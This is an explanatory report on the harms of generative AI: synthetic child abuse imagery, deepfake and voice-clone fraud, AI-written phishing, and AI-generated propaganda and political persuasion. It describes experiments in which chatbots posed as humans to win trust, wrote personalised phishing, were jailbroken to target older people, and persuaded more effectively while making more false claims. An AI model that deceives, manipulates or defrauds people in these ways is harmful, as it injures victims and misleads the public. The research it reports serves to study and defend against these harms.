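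New images of abuse survivors can prolong the harm after they have been rescued. In 2024 PetaPixel's *Grim Report Discovers First AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse Videos* reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had found models tailored to more than 100 known victims. Companies cannot block newly generated images as they block known abuse images, because the new ones have no digital fingerprint on file. Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect the recognised effects of circulating abuse images, such as post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, to persist when offenders multiply or alter the images. They also suggest that fabricated scenes could distort survivors' memories of the abuse, though researchers have yet to study this properly.

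A wholly synthetic image of child abuse shows no real child, so any harm is indirect, but the model that produced it may have been trained on images of real abuse. Researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned pictures, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material.

Investigators also have to work out whether the child in a realistic picture is real and needs help. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts. Searching for a child who doesn't exist takes time away from helping real ones. Offenders can exploit the same confusion by claiming that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated, a tactic known as the "deepfake defence".

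Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) quotes a representative of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, who argues that synthetic material normalises the exploitation of children and increases demand for abusive content, even when nobody can identify a victim. These effects are much harder to establish than the harm to a child whose picture someone has altered, because they depend on how the images change viewers.

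### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 3,443 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose from 193 to 491. Sixty-five per cent of the videos were in the most severe category under British law, compared with 33 per cent of the AI-made still images. The foundation suggests that the release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise.

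The number of still images seems to have fallen at the same time. The foundation assessed 15,036 AI-made images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025. Subtracting the videos leaves roughly 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025. Analysts told the foundation that offenders may have switched from making pictures to videos, which fits these figures.

The 6,310 still images from the first half of 2026 already exceed the total for 2025, but the number of still images fell in 2025, and the half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024. At this pace 2026 will easily set a record, but the longer-run growth is less dramatic than the headlines suggest.

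Nearly all the victims depicted are girls. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the illegal AI-made images that the foundation assessed in 2025, and Pandey reports 98 per cent for the first half of 2026, among images where analysts recorded age and sex. Some of the 2026 images showed children under two.

AI-made images were only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share could be higher if analysts mistook some synthetic images for photographs, and the IWF warns against using its findings to measure how common this material is worldwide.

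### What children report

Surveys can reach children whose pictures hotlines never see. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the police organisation INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT found that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. This figure must be an estimate scaled up from a sample. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. Global Issues overstates this finding by presenting it as the rate across all 11.

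Even the rate for the worst-affected countries may be too high, since a few mistaken answers can inflate a survey's estimate of a rare harm. Surveys also miss some cases, because children cannot report images they don't know about.

Thorn instead asked American children about their peers. One in ten minors in its 2023 survey knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. This shows that the practice had become familiar in schools, but it is a poor guide to how many children had made or appeared in such images. If a boy makes one fake and all 200 pupils in his year hear about it, all 200 can truthfully say that they know of a case.

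In a later Thorn survey, a small number of young people admitted making fake nudes of peers, using tools they had found through app stores, social media or web searches. Their reasons included arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that many of these children do not fully understand the consequences. The pictures can spread far beyond the school, and the child who made them may have committed a serious crime. In a separate survey of law enforcement professionals, 56 per cent had come across cases in which someone used a nudify tool on a minor.

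In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline. The IWF checks the images and sends digital fingerprints of illegal ones to internet companies so they can block copies. Report Remove received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal imagery.

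Reports of fakes to Report Remove rely on what the child believes, and "fake" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. According to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, reports of all kinds rose by 66 per cent in 2025, partly because of publicity in schools and cooperation with police. Some of the rise in reported fakes may therefore come from children who would not previously have known about the service. But the reports are better evidence of harm than a count of files on a forum, because they are requests for help from children who believe that someone has made a sexual picture of them.

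### Extortion with generated nudes

Sexual extortion, or "sextortion", means threatening to release sexual pictures of a person unless they pay, send more pictures or meet another demand. In the past, offenders usually had to trick the victim into sending a real picture first. With a generative model, they can create a fake one and threaten a child who has never shared anything sexual. The fake doesn't have to be perfect, because a frightened teenager may doubt that parents or classmates will believe the picture isn't real.

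The most direct estimate of how often extortionists threaten children with fabricated sexual images of them comes from Thorn and NCMEC, which published an analysis of financial extortion reports in 2024. Among the reports in which they could identify the offender's tactics, 11 per cent involved such threats. The share among all reports could be higher or lower, because many victims do not describe how the offender operated. The figure is also more than two years old, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

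British records show that sexual extortion is common, but not how much of it involves fakes. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found signs of extortion in 394 of the 1,175 Report Remove cases on which it took action, and 98 per cent of the extortion cases involved boys. Reports in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a press report that British police receive more than 110 reports of attempted child sextortion each month. Many of these cases involve real pictures that boys sent to someone posing as a girl or another teenager.

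Almost all the known extortion victims are boys, while almost all the AI-made abuse images that the foundation finds show girls. This is probably because the offenders want different things. Those who extort boys mostly demand money, and some also run other scams, while people who collect abuse images usually have a sexual interest in the children.

Researchers have documented the effects of extortion on children quite thoroughly, although mostly in cases with real pictures. Victims commonly experience shame, helplessness, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and extortion has preceded self-harm and suicide in several cases. They know much less about the effects on adults. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* notes that there is little data on how many people of any age receive threats to share intimate images.

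### Could synthetic images replace the abuse of real children?

Some people argue that synthetic child abuse images could reduce harm. The philosophers Moen and Sterri made a careful case for this in 2018, before today's image generators existed. They suggested that making and viewing such material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved, and that it might even prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children an outlet that hurts no one.

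The argument applies only to wholly synthetic images. It cannot justify altering a picture of a classmate or making new images of a past victim, because both involve a real child. Even an image of an invented child may come from a model trained on pictures of real abuse. A developer could in principle avoid this by carefully filtering the training data, but some of the models people have used were trained on such pictures.

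The evidence that pornography reduces sexual offending by providing an outlet is weak. Diamond and colleagues (2011) found that sex crimes in the Czech Republic, including child abuse, did not rise when pornography became more available, and some population studies have linked wider access to lower rates of offending. But many other things change in a country over the same years, and researchers cannot easily separate their effects from that of pornography. These studies also do not test AI-made images, which users can tailor and produce in any quantity.

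However, an anonymous survey of people who used child sexual abuse material on the dark web (Insoll et al., 2022) found that those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. Many also feared that their viewing would lead them to do something worse. These findings are worrying, but they don't prove that viewing causes abuse. People with a stronger sexual interest in children may both view more material and be more likely to approach a child. Those who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't.

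Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with harm reduction for drug users. A clinic can supervise a patient and measure each dose, while someone with an image generator can make unlimited images alone and may join online groups that encourage them to go further. The Internet Watch Foundation has found offenders discussing AI-made images as a way to draw other people towards real abuse material. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that believing the images harmless makes people more likely to offend. They also accept that some carefully controlled material might conceivably help certain people avoid offending, provided it did not depict real children or draw on images of them. Researchers would have to test this under strict ethical limits.

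The foundation's figures show little sign so far that synthetic images are pushing photographs of real abuse out of circulation, as some hope they will because they are cheaper to make. If only about 1 per cent of the images it recorded in 2025 came from AI, photographs still made up nearly all of the trade it could see, even allowing for some synthetic images that analysts missed. Offenders have also used photographs of abuse to train their models, so they still have a use for the photographs.

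Nobody has shown that synthetic sexual images of children prevent abuse or measured how often they lead to it. The possible benefit is speculative and would apply only to a narrow class of images, while children are already reporting altered pictures of themselves to hotlines. This is a good reason not to permit the material in the hope of preventing abuse.

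## How much fraud relies on cloned voices, fake video and machine-written messages?

Generative models now play a part in many kinds of fraud, but nobody knows how often, or how much money they help criminals take. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints from the public about internet crime, counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, about 2 per cent of the year's total. Losses in these complaints came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported that year. Most of the schemes are older than the models, which help with only some of the work of finding a victim, winning their trust and moving the money somewhere safe.

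### Calls in a familiar voice

In a distress scam, the caller poses as a relative who urgently needs money. Before voice cloning, the caller had to rely on sobbing, a bad line and the victim's imagination. Cloning software can now copy the relative's voice from a recording, and fraudsters use the same method to imitate executives requesting urgent payments. According to the FBI, victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, a small sum for internet fraud.

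Cloned voices can fool many listeners. In one experiment, listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

*VIPBench* (2026), a larger test, produced a less dramatic result. In it, 1,290 listeners judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much a pair sounded like the same person, a clone paired with its source averaged 0.59, while real recordings of two different people averaged 0.26. The result probably depends a good deal on the cloning software and the voices chosen. It is also hard to apply to a real call, because a mother knows her son's voice far better than these listeners knew the speakers, but she may be too frightened to listen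 carefully.

Many fraudulent callers don't need to clone a voice, because they pose as someone the victim has never heard, such as a bank employee. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with generic commercial voices. In the study, 22 people heard 16 short openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by software. They identified only 37.5 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing. They often relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for both, which may have made the human readers sound artificial. The test used only two human and two artificial voices, too few to show that people generally do worse than chance, but it suggests that listening for hesitations is poor protection.

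### The Arup video meeting

One of the best-known deepfake frauds took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The South China Morning Post reports that the employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. As instructed, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had been suspicious at first and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

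Hong Kong police found that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake. A senior officer, Baron Chan, told reporters that the fraudsters had taken YouTube video and audio of the people they were impersonating and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. They had recorded the videos in advance, and the figures on screen never had a conversation with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Police had made no arrests by early February. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said none of its internal systems had been compromised.

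The fraud therefore didn't require software that could imitate someone's face and voice while answering questions live. The fraudsters used an old trick, a confidential payment request from the boss, and added a video to overcome the employee's doubts. A check with head office eventually exposed the fraud and would have worked just as well before the first transfer.

Arup's loss was also exceptionally large, and one case of that size can distort a whole year's figures. The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. In all of 2025, it recorded $30.3 million in losses from such frauds where the complaint mentioned AI, only slightly more than Arup lost in a week.

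### Fake investments and long romances

Investment fraud is by far the largest category in the FBI's AI figures, with losses of $632 million. Fraudsters advertise fake opportunities on social media with generated videos of celebrities and business leaders, and use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Victims lose most of their money after this first contact, when a fake trading platform shows large profits and they decide to invest more.

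Some fraudsters spend weeks befriending or courting a victim before they mention investing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom had been trafficked to compounds in Southeast Asia and forced to work. Low-level workers contact strangers, pick out those who seem lonely and have money, and build a relationship by text. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victim to invest. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims or building relationships with them.

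Language models are already common in this work. All 34 insiders the team interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. They also routinely used face-swapping software on short video calls to convince victims that they were the person in the photographs. But none described a model running the whole relationship. They said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and that bosses did not trust software with the final stage.

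Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to find out whether a model could build the relationship on its own. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The program made typing errors, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

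Of the 22 people who finished, roughly ten (46 per cent) did so for the program and four (18 per cent) for the human. Participants also trusted the program more and sent it most of their messages. In a separate test, three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, probably because friendly chat looks harmless.

These results show that a model can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but not that it is better at fraud than a professional. The human partners had none of a scammer's experience or desperation. They also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. Installing a free app is a much smaller decision than handing over one's savings.

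### Forged identities

Generated pictures can also help a fraudster impersonate someone to a company. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists identification documents among the things scammers now make with AI. A forged driving licence can help somebody open a bank account to receive stolen money. Many banks also ask for a selfie or short video, and some fraudsters try to get round this check by feeding the app a fake video instead of the camera's picture.

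Some fraudsters use fake voices or faces in online job interviews. The FBI has received complaints about applicants whose lip movements did not match their speech, or who could be heard coughing but not seen doing so. Reported losses from employment fraud involving AI were only about $13 million, but this figure may not include the cost of later break-ins, and the impostors mostly seem to want access to company networks.

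There is little public evidence on how often forged documents succeed, and criminals have alternatives. Gressel and colleagues report that scam workers often set up dating and social media profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100. In Britain, losses from criminals applying for card accounts in other people's names fell by 17 per cent in 2025, to £16.1 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. This does not suggest a surge, but the figure covers only card accounts and could miss a rise elsewhere.

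### Personalised phishing

A phishing message imitates a legitimate one to make the recipient click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person, which used to require someone to research each target.

Early language models wrote less effective phishing emails than experts did. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people designed using a set of rules about persuasion. A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, into four groups. The researchers' program searched the web for each target, wrote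 a profile and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 35 to 73 per cent. The volunteers had told the researchers their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had reason to trust a relevant message. The experts had written a single email about research jobs for their whole group, so the AI matched a well-aimed mass email, which is less impressive than matching an expert who had studied each target.

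The difference in cost was more important. The team took about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, while an automated one cost around four cents. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it is not a replication.

A much larger test gave lower rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training. They ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid notice. About 10 per cent of the people who received a personalised AI email clicked, compared with about 4 per cent for generic emails, whether a model or a person had written them. Emails the researchers personalised by hand had the highest click rate, at 24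 per cent, although only 99 people received one.

These rates are probably closer to what a real attacker could expect, at least with models of that size, because the recipients were ordinary staff who had not volunteered for a study. However, they had been warned about phishing a week before the first emails. Having a model write the email made no clear difference on its own. The gain came from personalising it, which a model can do cheaply for thousands of people.

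Czybik and colleagues spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 emails by hand, and 24 people clicked. In 12 hours, their automated system could produce about 960 emails for under $30, enough for roughly 96 clicks. More information about a target didn't always help, since people with the largest online presence were less likely to click. This may be because the models turned long profiles into vague emails, or because such people are more careful.

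Older people are a common target for fraudsters. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a test in which 108 older volunteers in California were each sent one to three phishing emails written by chatbots. Some clicked, including on an email that Meta AI wrote in response to a request that openly stated a malicious purpose. The test shows that chatbot-written emails can deceive some older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether chatbots do this better than human fraudsters.

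In all these tests the researchers counted clicks, which do not always lead to theft. The victim may close the page, or a second login check may stop the attacker.

### What counts as AI-related

The FBI introduced its "AI Related" label in the 2025 report, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. The label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The table compares losses in those complaints with all reported losses from the same type of fraud.

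| Type of fraud | Losses where AI was mentioned | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19.5m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Romance and distress | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6m | $363m | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10.3m | $216m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |

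The FBI's full breakdown by type adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well short of its totals for AI, so some of these shares may be too low. The low figure for romance is also misleading, because the FBI assigns each complaint a single type. If a romance scammer persuades someone to buy fake cryptocurrency, the FBI may count the loss under investment.

The label can be wrong in both directions. An investor in a fake "AI trading" fund could mention AI even if the fraudsters never used it, while other victims never learn that a model was involved. The FBI treats the gap between the $632 million and all investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

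Any estimate of the true share depends heavily on the size of these errors. If half of the labelled losses involved a model, and victims mentioned AI in one in ten of the cases where fraudsters used it, the true share would be about 21 per cent of all losses. If victims instead mentioned it in half of those cases, the share would be about 4 per cent.

The answer also depends on what counts as relying on AI. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. If most of these groups work like the ones Gressel and colleagues studied, scammers may have used models in frauds that account for around a third of all reported losses. But if a worker uses ChatGPT to correct their grammar, the victim might well have lost the money anyway.

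### Has AI transformed fraud?

Tennant (2026), in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growing scale and sophistication of British fraud largely to AI, and points to record losses from investment, purchase and romance scams. The loss figures come from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, which sorts them by type of scam rather than by the technology used. UK Finance gives other reasons for the rise. Victims of these scams may take years to realise what has happened, so many cases recorded in 2025 probably began earlier. Banks' warnings also work poorly when a customer trusts the person they are paying.

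In Britain, losses to criminals who imitate a known person or institution fell in 2025. We would expect these losses to grow if voice cloning had transformed fraud. Losses to fraudsters posing as a company's boss fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021, and losses to those posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Cloning could still have made individual calls more convincing, but banks have improved their defences, for example by checking that the name on an account matches the intended recipient, and these defences seem to have outweighed any advantage cloning gave.

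The overall totals don't show a clear break either. British losses were £1.31 billion in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and £1.28 billion in 2025. American losses tripled over the same period, but they were already rising quickly, by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, and then grew by 21 to 33 per cent a year. Losses might have grown more slowly without generative models, but the trend doesn't directly show this.

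The evidence better supports the view that models mostly make old schemes cheaper. That could still matter a great deal, because an attack is profitable when the chance of success times the average takings exceeds the cost. Suppose one personalised email in 1,000 leads to a theft. If a worker earning $10 an hour spends 34 minutes on each email, the average theft has to bring in about $5,700 to break even. If each email costs four cents, it has to bring in only $40. Criminals could then afford to write individually to people who weren't worth the effort before. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large groups of targets, though this figure comes from an economic model, not from criminals' actual earnings.

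Even when messages are cheap to produce, criminals still need bank accounts to receive the money and people to launder it, and banks can block payments however well written the email is. The biggest change may come in romance fraud, where most of the work is conversation. Insiders said in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were cheaper than models, but Gressel and colleagues expect models to become cheaper than workers as prices fall. Gangs could then run far more conversations at once, without the compounds that police can raid.

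## What have generated propaganda and mass-produced text done?

Propagandists and political campaigns already use language models widely. In experiments, people who talk with a model that argues for a political position often change their opinions, but there is little evidence that generated messages have decided an election. The clearest harm so far is the time that editors, fact-checkers and volunteers spend sorting through the large amount of generated text.

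### How well models persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

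A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from a similar model. Giving the model details about the participant added less than one point to its persuasive effect, although personal details made a large difference in the phishing tests.

The team also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. When it chose the replies, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop shifted people's opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, as much as one version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this method could let people bypass the safeguards on hosted models. However, the second model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that open-weight models could do as well without it.

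The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all the models, about 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

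The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for them is that a model pressed for more facts starts to run out of accurate ones, though the people it persuades are still misinformed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing models with people who had cash incentives to win. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to a chat about something else.

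| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13.9 |

The models' advantage came mainly from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team made a model write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Those who had received more false claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up.

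Models can also influence how much people give to charity. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. Among the people the team could reach again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

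### Persuasion in everyday use

In these experiments, researchers pay participants to discuss politics, which few people choose to do with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it regularly.

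In one experiment, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally over eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a model openly tried to change their minds. In a hypothetical vote, the covert persuasion would have moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21. A more sensitive measure of opinion did detect a slight shift from the covert persuasion, of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

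Forty per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains why the covert conversations had less effect than the open one. Even if the whole covert effect came from the other 60 per cent, the effect among them would have been only about a sixth of the open conversation's. The covert chatbot usually mentioned the policy only in passing, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

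The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the team measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain several months later, not much more than the covert effect.

Social media differs even more from the persuasion experiments. Someone scrolling through a feed may read a post for only a few seconds, and the next post may argue the opposite. Most generated propaganda also consists of posts and articles, which persuade less than conversation. A propagandist could get more attention by posing as a friend and messaging people privately for weeks, as romance scammers do, but the experiments did not test that.

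### What influence operations have done with models

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed network, before and after its operators began using a language model. The team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site had doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as credible and persuasive as the older ones.

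The operators may have expanded for other reasons at the same time, so the change may not be entirely due to the model. The survey measured how people reacted to articles the researchers gave them, not how many people found the site on their own.

The BBC reported in December 2023 that members of the US Congress had repeated a false claim, spread by DCWeekly, that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought two yachts with American aid money. A propagandist could have invented this story without a generative model. The site's generated articles probably helped mainly by making it look like a busy news outlet.

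Developers have disclosed many smaller operations. OpenAI disrupted four China-linked operations between March and June 2025, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). In one, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", the operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party. They then used ChatGPT to write an article claiming the game had been widely criticized.

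Influence operations that used AI mostly had small audiences. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a Russian operation aimed at Germany's election that had 1,755 Telegram subscribers and about 27,000 X followers. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, told NPR that these operations generally hadn't gained more engagement by using AI. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini models, but this figure doesn't measure readership.

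Blocking one tool may not stop a propaganda campaign. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI found only scattered posts that matched the plan, and few people had engaged with them.

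A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload reached more people. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that it produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024. Its TikTok videos got about 3 million views before the platform restricted the accounts, though viewers may not have believed them. Bluesky suspended 65 per cent of the campaign's fake accounts on its network, while researchers said X had done very little.

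The campaign also emailed its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate. Publishing a correction brings the fake to a larger audience, and even deciding to ignore it usually takes time.

Another Russian network, Pravda, may be publishing largely to influence chatbots. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. They asked specifically about claims the network had spread, so ordinary users would get such answers much less often. But chatbots could spread these claims to people who would never visit a propaganda site.

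According to Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Taiwan's security service reportedly found over half a million posts linked to China that had been manipulated or generated with AI. The figure doesn't measure how many people read the posts, and "manipulated" could include ordinary editing. Even if no single post convinces anyone, people may come to think that most of their neighbours hold a view if enough accounts repeat it.

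Public records of foreign influence operations may become less complete. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had cut the offices that shared information about foreign influence with companies. If the number of reported operations falls in the future, it could be because fewer people are looking for them.

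### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US election, many experts expected deepfakes to cause serious trouble. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that 16 states passed laws on AI in campaigns. After the election, there was little evidence of harm. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* describes a review by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied. The researchers identified only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European Parliament elections.

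If generated messages changed the vote of one person in 200, ordinary polls would not detect the effect, but it could still decide a very close race. The reviews are therefore better evidence against a large effect than against any effect.

Much of the political content was not meant to deceive. In Indonesia, the party Golkar made a video in which the late dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024), and viewers knew that he was dead. Interviews for *Generative Propaganda*, a study of India and Taiwan with the same main title as the work on DCWeekly, suggest that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because this reduced their legal and reputational risks and because they wanted to persuade people more than deceive them.

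Three US presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves in 2024, according to the Social Science Research Council. OpenAI suspended two of the chatbots, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s returned after his campaign switched to another company's model.

By the 2026 midterms, AI-generated advertising had become a large business. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a count more than 3,000 times higher than the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the US, found a similar rise during the campaign. The table combines figures from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured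 $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| Count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

These sums are what campaigns paid to show the ads, not to generate them, and they include ads that used AI only for something like stock footage of a handshake, so they don't measure spending on deepfakes. The researchers found the ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, so the true share without a disclaimer could well be higher.

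In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 US candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found that AI-generated content also increased in this ordinary campaign material, that campaigns often did not disclose it, and that challengers used more of it than incumbents did.

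State laws seemed to make little difference. Candidates in states with rules on AI in elections used modestly less AI in federal races, but not in state or local ones. Most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so campaigns could legally use AI to generate a candidate's list of policies. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the laws discourage deceptive deepfakes.

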